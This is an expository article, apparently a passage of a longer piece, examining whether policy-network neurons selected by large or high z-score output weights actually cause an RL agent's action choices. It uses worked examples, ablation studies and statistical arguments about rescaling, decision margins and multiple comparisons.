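# Do Neurons with Large Output Weights Cause an Agent's Choice of Action?

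## How a policy network chooses an action, and what it means for a neuron to cause the choice

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes an environment and takes an action. It might play a video game, balance a pole or steer a robot. In many agents, a neural network called the policy network picks the action by using what the agent observes to compute a score for each available action. Training adjusts the thousands or millions of numbers inside the network until the scores lead to good results, but nobody specifies what any one number is for. Researchers in interpretability study how trained networks work inside, and they often want to know which of the network's small internal units, its neurons, are responsible for a particular action. A quick way to find candidates is to pick the neurons with unusually strong connections to that action, but those neurons may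 not cause the agent to choose it.

### From observation to action

A standard neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The function's output is the neuron's activation. A common activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

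For example, an agent might slide a paddle to catch a falling ball. It observes two numbers, the ball's sideways distance from the paddle (negative if the ball is to the left) and the ball's height. It has one hidden layer of four neurons, A to D, and three actions: left, stay and right. Neuron A has a weight of −1 on the distance, a weight of 0 on the height, and a bias of −1. If the ball is 3 units to the left and 4 units up, neuron A's sum is (−1 × −3) + (0 × 4) − 1 = 2, so its activation is 2. If the ball were 3 units to the right, the sum would be −4 and the ReLU would set the activation to 0. Neuron A is therefore active only when the ball is more than 1 unit to the left.

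Each hidden neuron also has an output weight for each action, the number that multiplies its activation on the way to that action's score.

| Neuron | Activation in this state | Weight to left | Weight to stay | Weight to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An action's logit is its raw score. Ignoring output biases, the logit for left is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 3.0 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.6. The same calculation gives 1.6 for stay and −0.3 for right.

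An agent can turn logits into an action in two ways. It can act greedily, taking the action with the highest logit (the argmax). Or it can convert the logits into probabilities and sample an action from them. The conversion is usually the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Here it gives left 86.5%, stay 11.7% and right 1.8%. The same network can behave quite differently under the two methods. In one of Santana's examples, an agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its scores varied a good deal while it sampled actions during training, but the learned policies reached the maximum score of 500 every time they ran greedily.

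Real policy networks have the same form but more inputs, neurons and actions. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained agents to play Atari games. Each agent's network takes in 128 numbers from the console's memory, passes them through two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and outputs a score for each of 18 actions. The last hidden layer alone has 64 × 18 = 1,152 output weights.

### The shortcut as a procedure

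With a network of that shape, someone looking for the neurons behind one action, say "fire", could proceed like this:

1. Take the 64 output weights that run from the last hidden layer to "fire".
2. Compute their mean and standard deviation, and turn each weight into a z-score: the weight minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. If the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation 0.15, a weight of 0.50 has a z-score of 3.2.
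3. Keep the neurons whose z-score exceeds a threshold, typically 2 or 3. Both numbers are conventions.
4. Name those neurons after the action: they are now "fire neurons".

Nothing in the procedure runs the network. It needs no game and no recorded play, which is much of its appeal.

There are also decent reasons to expect large output weights to identify the neurons that cause an action. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small policy networks directly, without training. To make a network follow a rule such as "if two measurements are both high enough, select this action", the method builds a neuron whose activation is 1 exactly when both conditions hold, then gives it a large weight to the action. Here, the large weight correctly identifies the neuron responsible for the action. Weights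 in trained networks carry information too. Kundu gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 only the weights of four Atari agents and a description of their inputs and actions, and it named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, partly from how the output layer separated the actions. Current work also assumes that larger weights are more important. *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion* (2026) infers the importance of a robot's body parts from the size of the weights on its inputs.

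But the hand-written rule works because its author controlled both the weight and the activation. Training does not guarantee that a neuron with a large output weight will be active when the network chooses an action. In the paddle network, neuron C has the largest weight to left, twice that of neuron A, so selecting neurons by weight would pick it first. With the ball in the example's position, however, C's activation is zero, so it adds nothing to any logit.

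### Three claims about one neuron

Calling a neuron a "fire neuron" can mean that it has a large output weight to "fire", that its activation tends to be high when the agent fires and low otherwise, or that changing its activation changes whether the agent fires.

The stored weights show whether a neuron's output weight is large. Showing that its activity correlates with the action requires running the agent and recording both, and showing that the activity affects the action requires changing the activity. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to separate the question "Does A correlate with B?" from "Does changing A change B?" A correlation isn't enough to show that A affects B, because some other factor may drive both. They argue that interpretability papers often report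 associations in causal language. An output weight fits awkwardly into the scheme because it is a limited causal fact rather than a correlation. It determines how far the logit moves for each unit of activation, but not how active the neuron gets or whether the logit moves enough to change the choice.

The word "cause" applies only to the claim about changing the activity. A neuron is causally responsible for a choice in a given state if changing its activation there, with the agent's observation held fixed, changes the action the agent chooses. Across many states, responsibility is a matter of degree, and the natural measure is the flip rate, the share of tested states in which the intervention changes the action. This definition can miss neurons that back each other up. If either of two neurons is enough to keep an action ahead, removing only one doesn't change the choice, so neither counts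 as responsible by itself, even though removing both would change it.

In ablation, the simplest such intervention, the experimenter fixes a neuron's activation at zero or another value and runs the network again (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*). If the action changes, the neuron's usual activity was necessary for the choice in that state.

In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) trained an agent to play blackjack. Its network estimates the future reward of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. They matched neurons in the last hidden layer with descriptions of the hands that activate them. Neuron 28 was active on totals of 17 to 21, and its output weights were 0.37 to stick (take no more cards) and 0.16 to hit (take another). They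 present such weights as the neuron's contribution to action selection. As a causal check, they changed the player's total from 20 to 14, and neuron 28 switched off and the agent hit instead of sticking. But changing the hand changes the input to the whole network, so a neuron that tracked the total but had output weights of zero would have passed the same test. Testing neuron 28 itself would mean leaving the hand at 20, setting only that neuron's activation to zero and seeing whether the agent still sticks.

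Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, instead measured the correlation between each neuron's activation and the control output of an agent that swings a pole upright on a cart. They took a high correlation to indicate the neuron's "exclusive contribution" to movement in one direction. They also ran ablations, but on blocks of at least 15 neighbouring neurons, so the results cannot establish what any single neuron contributes.

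A network can also contain information that doesn't determine what the agent does. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) studies agents built on language models and finds states in which a simple readout of the hidden layers identifies the better action, but the agent takes the worse one.

No published study appears to have selected an agent's neurons by a z-score on their output weights and then ablated them alongside matched controls, meaning unselected neurons from a similar layer with similar activity. The blackjack study seems to come about as close to this procedure as any published work on agents.

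### What an intervention can change

"Changing the neuron changed the output" is ambiguous because "output" could mean an action's logit, its probability, the action chosen, or the return, and a change in one can leave the next unchanged. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less.

In the paddle network, ablating neuron B to zero lowers the logit for left from 3.6 to 3.2 and its probability from 86.5% to 85.8%, so the greedy agent still goes left. Ablating neuron C changes nothing. Ablating neuron A brings the logits to 0.6 for left, 1.2 for stay and 0.7 for right, so the agent stays where it is. The choice depends on the decision margin, which is the logit of one action minus the logit of its rival. In the intact network, left leads stay by 2.0. Neuron A contributes 2 × (1.5 − 0.2) = 2.6 to that margin, so ablating it puts stay ahead by 0.6.

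In trained networks, too, an ablation can change a logit substantially without changing the decision. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports ablations in a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In one case the logit of a legal move fell from 8.56 to 4.05, still well above the illegal moves at about 2.19. In another it ended at 2.60, just above the illegal moves at 2.26. The ablations had a large effect on the logit in every case, but the paper counts the prediction as wrong only where the logit fell to 1.61, below some illegal moves.

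Sometimes a neuron's effect on a logit does change the choice. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a network that solves Sudoku-like puzzles, using 1,000 boards where two cells each had only one possible digit. Ablating the neurons tied to the cell that the network was about to fill lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by only 0.66. The network had split its probability about evenly between the two cells, so this drop was enough to make it choose the other one. The other cell also serves as a control on the same board, which makes this much better evidence than a drop in one logit.

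For a game-playing agent, the clearest separation of these measures comes from Weiyi Jiang's *Using Action-Conditioned Lookahead in a Learned Game Policy* (2026). The agent plays Tank Trouble, a duel between tanks in a maze, and has 18 actions. In some versions, a short simulation of which movements would dodge incoming fire adds a bonus to the logits, with a strength the agent learned in training. Jiang tested this bonus rather than a single neuron, but the same measurements would work for a neuron. Jiang ran trained agents on 9,216 recorded states with and without the bonus. In the versions that also received the dodge scores as an input, removing the bonus changed the greedy action in only 4 to 6 states, a flip rate below 0.07%, and shifted about 0.06 percentage points of probability on average. A real connection can have so little effect because the greedy action stays the same as long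 as its logit lead over every other action is larger than the amount by which the intervention reduces that lead. The states came from continuous play and many are similar, so the exact rate is only a rough estimate.

Agents trained with both the input and the bonus won more often than agents trained with the input alone, by 1.23 percentage points against one opponent and 2.33 against another, with wide uncertainty over three training runs. Because this comparison is between agents that were trained differently, it does not measure how much the bonus influences a trained agent's choices.

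Return is the measure furthest removed from the choice. One changed action at a critical moment can lose a game, while a hundred changed actions in a quiet stretch may leave the return unchanged. A fall in return also doesn't show which choices changed. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ablating one neuron cut a Pong agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4, although that neuron's activity barely distinguished one action from another. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) insist on separating an agent's behaviour from its outcomes and criticise earlier explanations for conflating the two. A test of what causes a choice should therefore measure the action chosen, or the action's probability if the agent samples.

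### What a wrong label costs

Suppose an engineer monitors a "fire neuron" for early warning that an agent is about to shoot. If the neuron has a large weight but is seldom active, other neurons will cause most of the shots, and the engineer will get no warning of them. If the neuron's activity accompanies shooting without causing it, the warning may work well until conditions change and the two no longer occur together. An engineer who sets the neuron to zero to stop the agent from shooting has a worse problem, because the agent may keep shooting, or some other action that nobody was checking may change.

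Sajjad and colleagues list controlling a model's behaviour as one use of finding its relevant neurons, and editing agents through their weights is already practical. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of an agent for MountainCar, a standard control task in which a car must get up a hill. One round of edits raised the agent's success rate from 0% to 100% over 1,024 episodes. Edits can also cause failures that are easy to miss. In one of Gross's runs, a language model changed a network's weights to bring its choices closer to a list of optimal actions. Agreement with the list rose to 98.4%, but the agent no longer met its safety requirement. The failure was found because a separate program computed the behaviour of the whole policy.

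## What an output weight shows by itself

The case for trusting output weights is strong, because it rests on exact arithmetic. In the last layer of a policy network, the logit of an action is

logit = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where b is the action's bias, h₁ to hₙ are the activations of the last hidden layer, and w₁ to wₙ are those neurons' output weights to the action. No activation function follows the sum. If neuron 7's activation rises by one unit and the others stay the same, the logit rises by exactly w₇. That is true in every state, including states the agent has never met, whereas a correlation may hold only for the kind of play that someone recorded.

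The same arithmetic gives the result of an intervention. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) studies replacing a neuron's activation with a constant. In the last layer, this changes each logit by exactly the neuron's output weight for that logit times the change in activation. Anyone who knows the original activation can therefore calculate the effect of an ablation without running it.

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, designed an agent to make its weights even more informative. The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In place of each ReLU, its network multiplies two weighted sums, which makes each action's logit a fixed quadratic function of the signals entering the last hidden layer. Linear algebra can split this function into patterns (eigenvectors), each with a strength, using only the weights.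 When they deleted all but the strongest pattern for each action, the agent still solved nearly every maze, so they could find patterns sufficient for the task from the weights alone. But solving a maze is a weak test, because the agent could still do it, in more steps, after they removed its entire last convolutional layer. Each pattern also combines many signals, so the result doesn't single out any neuron.

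### Only differences between actions count

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't affect an agent's choice of action. The highest logit stays the highest, and the softmax probabilities don't change because the numerator and denominator are multiplied by the same factor. A neuron with an output weight of 5 to every action therefore has no influence on the choice, however active it is.

What matters is the difference between a neuron's weights to two competing actions. For actions L and R, the decision margin is

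margin = (b_L − b_R) + (w_L1 − w_R1)h₁ + … + (w_Ln − w_Rn)hₙ

For neuron 28 of the blackjack agent, the weights to stick and to hit differ by only 0.21. In the paddle network, neuron B has a weight of 0.4 to left and 0.6 to right, so its activity narrows left's lead over right, even though the weight to left alone looks like mild support for going left.

The z-score procedure doesn't account for this difference because it doesn't use a neuron's weights to the other 17 actions. A simple fix is to first subtract each neuron's average weight over all actions. For a particular pair of actions, it is even better to use the difference between the neuron's two weights.

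### A weight needs an activation

A neuron's contribution is its weight times its activation, which is why neuron C in the paddle network added nothing. Training on the task alone may do little to prevent a neuron that is always off from having large output weights. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every set of weights that solves a given task equally well in a two-layer network without activation functions. In their formula, output weights from parts of the hidden layer that no training input reaches can take any value, because every training input multiplies them by zero.

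A ReLU neuron that is off in every training state also causes none of the agent's current choices, even if its output weight is large. But the weight will matter if a new state switches the neuron on, so a large weight is still a reason for an engineer to look at the neuron.

### The scale of a ReLU neuron is arbitrary

The size of a weight depends on the units of whatever it multiplies. *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates this with a model whose two inputs have weights of 10 and 0.1. If the second input is a distance in metres and someone converts it to kilometres, its weight has to rise from 0.1 to 100 to keep the predictions the same, which makes it the larger of the two weights.

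Hidden ReLU neurons have no natural units either. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that a network computes the same function if we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by that number. In the paddle network, doing this to neuron A with a factor of 10 raises its activation from 2 to 20 and lowers its weight to left from 1.5 to 0.15, so its contribution is still 3.

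This is a serious problem for z-scores. Multiplying the earlier "fire" neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.05 and the z-score from 3.2 to about 0.3, but the agent plays exactly as before. Scaling in the other direction could lift any neuron with a positive weight over the threshold.

Asiaee measured how much this can change a selection, using an image classifier with 256 neurons in its last hidden layer. The test multiplied each neuron's activation by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor, which changed the logits by less than 0.00001. Selecting half the neurons by weight magnitude before and after this rescaling gave two sets with an overlap of 0.359 (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either), close to the overlap of about 0.333 expected for two random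 halves.

In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) show how rescaling can affect a method that relies on weight size. They deleted the smallest weights of a trained image classifier, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and retrained it. With 80% of the weights deleted, accuracy was 66.5%. When they first rescaled the classifier at random, without changing what it computed, accuracy was 15.8%. With 20% deleted, rescaling made almost no difference (69.0% against 68.7%). These figures are weak evidence of how far off a z-score would be for a typical agent, because the researchers deleted individual weights throughout the network and used scaling factors of up to 4,096.

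### Does training fix the scale?

Agents are not rescaled at random after training, so one could defend output weights by arguing that training sets their scale sensibly. The best argument for this concerns weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. *PathProx* (2022) proves that when this penalty and the training error are jointly minimised, every ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have the same overall size, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares.

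*Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) explains that rescaling a neuron doesn't change the function, so training settles on the scale with the smallest penalty. If a neuron's incoming weights have size 8 and its outgoing weights have size 2, the penalty is 8² + 2² = 68. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing weights makes both sizes 4 and lowers the penalty to 4² + 4² = 32, the minimum over all scales.

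In a balanced network, a neuron with a large output weight must also have large incoming weights, so its contribution can change steeply as its inputs change. Weight decay also counteracts the two problems described earlier. If a neuron has a weight of 5 to each of two actions, setting both weights to zero leaves a softmax policy unchanged and reduces the sum of squares by 50. (An agent whose outputs are estimates of reward, like the blackjack agent, needs the shared part to get the estimates right.) If a neuron is off in every training state, only weight decay acts on its weights, and it shrinks them towards zero. Braun and colleagues find the same in their simpler networks, where the solutions with the smallest squared weights have zero weight in the parts of the hidden layer that no input reaches.

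I would expect a heavily regularised agent to have fewer misleading weights, then.

However, this guarantee holds only at the exact minimum, which real training only approaches, and it doesn't apply to an agent trained without weight decay. It also doesn't determine how many neurons share a job. If one ReLU neuron is replaced with nine copies, each with incoming and outgoing weights a third as large, each copy contributes a ninth as much, so the total contribution and the sum of squared weights stay the same. A neuron with an output weight of 3 would become nine neurons with output weights of 1, none of which stands out. How much weight decay helps in practice has to be measured, and the best data come from regularised image classifiers.

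Another reply is that many agents don't use ReLU. The Atari agents that Kundu trained use tanh, a function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. Doubling the input to a tanh doesn't double its output, so, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, the rescaling trick fails. This makes output weights much more informative. A tanh neuron with a weight difference of 0.1 between two actions can move the margin between them by at most 0.2. A ReLU neuron's activation has no upper limit, so a small weight difference doesn't limit how far the neuron can move the margin.

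The sign of a tanh neuron's weight is still arbitrary. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) describes the changes that leave such a network's function intact: reordering the neurons in a layer, and reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. Reversing the signs turns a weight of 0.50 to "fire" into −0.50, so a rule that keeps only z-scores above 3 would select the neuron in one version and reject it in the other. The scale of a weight can also be partly arbitrary in practice, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero, and a neuron whose summed input is always small can be rescaled with hardly any effect.

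### Neurons in earlier layers

A neuron before the last hidden layer has output weights to the next layer's neurons, so its effect on an action depends on whether those neurons are active and on their own output weights. Suppose neuron P feeds two ReLU neurons, G and H, with a weight of 2 to each. G has a weight of 3 to "fire" and H has a weight of −3. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the results gives 6 − 6 = 0, which makes P look irrelevant. But each extra unit of P's activation raises the logit for "fire" by 6 in a state where only G is active, and lowers it by 6 where only H is active.

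Gonon and colleagues write the output of any ReLU network as a sum over all the routes through it. Each route contributes the product of its weights times the input it starts from, but only if every neuron along it is active. Which routes contribute therefore depends on the state, so P's influence on "fire" has no single value that holds in every state, as it would if P were in the last layer. In language models, some neurons also act through normalisation, which rescales a layer's whole output and so affects every logit at once.

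### Five neurons, worked through

A small example combines most of these points. An agent chooses between L and R, and the bias on L is 6 lower than the bias on R. Its last hidden layer has five neurons, unrelated to those in the paddle network, and it encounters three states.

| Neuron | Weight to L | Weight to R | Difference | Activation in states 1, 2, 3 | Contribution to the margin | Choices that flip if it is set to zero |
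|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | none |
| B | 4 | −1 | 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | state 2 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0, 4, 10 | 0, 4, 10 | states 2 and 3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 4, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | none |

Adding the bias to the contributions gives margins of −3, 1 and 7, so the agent picks R in the first state and L in the other two.

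The neurons rank A, B, C, D, E by weight to L. The top two have no effect on any choice, because A pushes L and R up equally and B is never on. Ranking by weight difference removes A from the top but moves B into first place. D has the smallest nonzero weight to L, yet it has the largest effect. Setting it to zero brings all three margins to −3, so the agent picks R every time. Setting C to zero gives margins of −6, −2 and 4, which changes only the second choice.

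E's activation matches D's exactly, so it would correlate with the agent's choices just as well, but it has no effect on them. Neurons like E can exist in real networks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) describes a training method that adds new neurons with outgoing weights of zero so that they don't disturb what the network has already learned.

The result for D also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Fixing D at its average over the three states, about 4.67, makes every margin about 1.67, so the agent always picks L and only the first choice flips. Setting D to zero flipped only the second and third choices. Fixing C at its average changes nothing, since C never varies. So C adds a constant push towards L, but it doesn't make the agent act differently in different states.

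### Scores that combine weight and activity

Gonon and colleagues propose a score that offers one way to repair the weight ranking without recording any play. For each weight, the score adds up the sizes of the products of the weights along every route that passes through it. Rescaling doesn't change the score. In their experiment, using it to remove 80% of a classifier's weights left the classifier with 66.0% accuracy, whether or not they had rescaled it first. But the score includes routes that never switch on, so a neuron like B could still score highly.

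Other scores also use the neuron's activity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* finds neurons that a network can spare by multiplying the size of a neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing weights. It then refines the score by using the activation's distance from its average instead. In *STADE*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef and colleagues (2025) derive when each version is right. Suppose an input has weight w, and its value has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Removing the input causes an average squared error in the output of σ²w² if the bias can change to compensate, and (σ² + μ²)w² if it cannot.

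These two cases correspond to the two ablations of neuron D. Letting the bias make up for the loss is the same as fixing the activation at its average, which is why *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) uses the variance of a neuron's activation. Leaving the bias alone is the same as setting the activation to zero. In the five-neuron example, multiplying weight difference by standard deviation gives D a score of 4.1 and every other neuron zero, and D is the only neuron that flips a choice when fixed at its average. Replacing the standard deviation with the root mean square gives D 6.2, C 3.0 and the others zero, which matches the order from setting each neuron to zero.

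Tests on a language model, Llama-7B, show that the theory's assumptions matter. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from one type of layer and measured perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity was 37.1 when they chose the weights by the standard-deviation score and 44.4 when they used a score that ignores the mean. For another type of layer, they assumed that the inputs average zero, so the two scores should agree. With 80% of the weights removed, perplexity was 689.7 with the standard-deviation score and 8.4 with the other, so the inputs probably did not average zero.

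Rescaling doesn't change a weight-times-activity score, because the factor that divides the weight also multiplies the spread of the activation. Asiaee uses the variance of the activation times the sum of the squared outgoing weights, and the selections were identical before and after rescaling in every run. However, this score is flawed for explaining choices because it includes effects that are equal for all actions. If neuron A's activation had a variance of 1, A would score 50 and D about 8.4, although A would never affect a choice. Subtracting each neuron's average weight over the actions before computing the score would fix this.

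Asiaee also tested whether the score finds neurons that matter to the network's decisions. The test kept half of the classifier's 256 neurons and fixed the rest at their averages. It then gave some of the kept neurons the activations they had on other images, and compared the class the reduced network chose with the class the full network chose after the same swap. The two classes matched 67.5% of the time when the score selected the neurons to keep, 53.8% when they were selected at random, and 66.6% when they were selected by variance alone, without output weights. The difference between the score and variance alone is within the noise, so in that network the output weights added little to what could be learned from the neurons' activity.

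All activity-based scores require running the agent, which removes much of the shortcut's appeal. They also depend on the states in the recording. A neuron that is active only in emergencies will score close to zero if the recording contains no emergencies.

The scores also don't account for the margin. Raising the bias in the five-neuron example from −6 to 20 changes the margins to 23, 27 and 33. Setting any one neuron to zero then no longer flips any choice, yet every score stays the same. Asiaee does take the margin into account, proving that a choice cannot change if the leading logit is ahead by more than twice the largest change in any logit. Zeroing C moves one logit by 3, so the choice in the third state, with its margin of 7, cannot change. The guarantee does not cover the second state, where the margin is only 1 and zeroing C flips the choice.

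Scores for single neurons also poorly predict the effect of removing several at once. Even in the last layer, where the neurons' contributions to a margin add up, removing two neurons can flip the choice when removing either one alone would not. Asiaee measured how strongly neurons in the classifier interact in their effect on its error, on a scale where 0 means no interaction and values near 1 mean that interactions dominate. For random groups of 32 neurons, the average was 0.85. Removing neurons in two rounds, with scores recomputed before the second, raised agreement with the full network from 58.4% to 61.4%.

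## What a z-score threshold on weights can and cannot select

The shortcut converts output weights to z-scores before selecting neurons. A z-score only measures how rare a weight is within a reference group, the set of weights that supplies the mean and standard deviation. A statistical threshold for "large" can therefore select neurons whose weights are rare but have little effect.

If 63 of 64 neurons have a weight of 0 to "fire" and the other has a positive weight, that neuron's z-score is 7.9 whether its weight is 0.001 or 1,000. If all 64 neurons have the same large positive weight to "fire", the standard deviation is zero and none of them has a z-score. In the five-neuron agent described earlier, neuron D had the largest effect on the agent's choices, but its weight to L has a z-score of −0.9.

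The z-score also measures a weight's distance from the mean, not from zero. If the weights to an action average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a neuron with a weight of 0 has a z-score of −3.3. A rule that selects every weight more than three standard deviations from the mean would include this neuron, although it has no connection to the action.

Sometimes a weight stands out only because of the units of its input. In one MountainCar agent that Kundu trained, the weights on one input were as large as 17, while weights elsewhere were at most 0.8. Claude took that input to be the car's velocity, which never exceeds 0.07. At top speed, a weight of 17 contributes about 1.2, the same as a weight of 0.8 on an input of 1.5.

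### The choice of reference group

The earlier "fire" neuron had a weight of 0.50 and a z-score of 3.2 among the 64 weights to "fire". The same weight has different z-scores in other reference groups. The means and standard deviations below are invented, but they could all occur together in one network with the shape of Kundu's Atari agents.

| Reference group | Number of weights | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score of the weight 0.50 |
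|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to "fire" | 64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 3.2 |
| All weights from the last hidden layer to the actions | 1,152 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| All weights in the network | 13,440 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| The neuron's own weights to the 18 actions | 18 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 3, the neuron counts as a "fire neuron" when compared with the first and third groups but not the other two. The second score is low because other actions have larger weights than "fire" does. The third is high because the whole output layer has larger weights than the layers before it, a difference unrelated to this neuron. The fourth score, which is the closest of the four to the decision margin, is low because the neuron raises all the logits by similar amounts and so hardly favours "fire" over the other actions.

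*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) reports that the typical size of a weight in 12 language models varied more than tenfold across layers and model families. A threshold on the pooled weights of such a network would select mainly from the layers with the largest weights. Standardising each weight matrix separately removes the difference in size, but Ding found that the shape of the distribution also differs between types of matrix, so a z-score of 3 can be rarer in one type than in another.

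The treatment of signs matters just as much, because an analyst could describe any of three different rules as "a z-score threshold of 3". Among 1,152 weights drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, a rule that keeps z-scores above 3 selects 1.6 on average. A rule that also keeps z-scores below −3 selects 3.1, about half of which lower the logit for "fire" when their neurons have positive activations. A third rule computes z-scores from the absolute weights, which have a higher mean and a smaller spread. It therefore selects every weight more than about 2.6 of the original standard deviations from zero, or 10.6 weights on average.

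### Large weights by chance

In a normal distribution, 4.55% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean and 0.27% lie more than three. An output layer with 1,152 normally distributed weights will therefore have about 52 weights beyond the two-standard-deviation threshold and about 3 beyond the three-standard-deviation threshold, even if no neuron is special.

For a single action with 64 independent weights, the chance that at least one weight has a z-score above 3 is about 8%. If an analyst repeats the search for all 18 actions, the chance of finding at least one such weight rises to 79%. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, show the same effect for a standard normal distribution. A single value reaches 3 with a probability of 0.135%, but the probability is 5.3% for the largest of 40 values and 12.6% for the largest of 100.

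Statisticians correct for this by raising the threshold when there are more comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, it raises the threshold to about 3.4 for 64 weights and 4.1 for 1,152, counting both positive and negative extremes. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the selected items. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this approach to features inside language models and warns that interventions need correction too. If 512 interventions have no effect and each is tested at the 5% level, about 26 will still look significant.

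In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, without a correction for multiple comparisons, found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Several components of the random network's activity correlated significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether film reviews were positive. The correlations were weak, and a correction would probably remove them.

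Even after correction, a z-score is not evidence about behaviour. A stored weight has no measurement error, so the significance test concerns the process that produced the weights. Its null hypothesis is that this weight came from the same distribution as the others. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that the weight is atypical, but not that the neuron affects the action, which depends on the neuron's activation and the decision margin. Nor does a typical weight show that a neuron has no effect, since 64 neurons with typical weights can together decide every choice the agent makes.

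### Trained weights are often not normal

All these figures assume a normal distribution. Many networks start with normally distributed weights, but training changes them. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained a three-layer network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits. Its weights had heavier tails than a normal distribution, so very large values were more common. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, fitted them reasonably well.

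The difference is small at a threshold of 2 but large at the thresholds that people treat as strict. For 1,152 weights, the expected numbers beyond each threshold in either direction are:

| Threshold | Normal weights | Laplace weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 | 68 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 4.0 |

If the weights follow a Laplace distribution, finding 17 beyond a threshold of 3 is unremarkable. The Bonferroni threshold of 4.1 also fails, because three or four weights would still exceed it on average, when almost always none should.

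We can't assume that an agent's weights follow a Laplace distribution either. Fortuin and colleagues found heavy-tailed weights in the early layers of a deeper image classifier and nearly normal weights in the later ones. Ding found that the middle 80% of the weights in most matrices stayed close to a normal distribution, while training pushed a few isolated weights far into the tail. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) notes that a histogram of weights can look like a Laplace distribution, a slightly heavy-tailed distribution or a mixture of several distributions, and that nobody can tell these apart by eye.

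A z-score threshold works best on Ding's pattern, in which nearly all the weights look like random draws and a handful lie far outside. The threshold then separates out the neurons that training affected differently, which are reasonable ones to test first. Under a smooth heavy-tailed distribution, neurons just above the threshold differ little from those just below.

### When large weights hide one another

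Thresholds can also miss plainly unusual weights, because an extreme weight raises the mean and standard deviation of its own group, which limits its z-score. With the usual sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1, the largest possible z-score in a group of n is (n − 1)/√n. For 10 neurons that is 2.85, so none can reach 3, however large its weight. Some software divides by n instead, which makes the limit for 10 neurons exactly 3.

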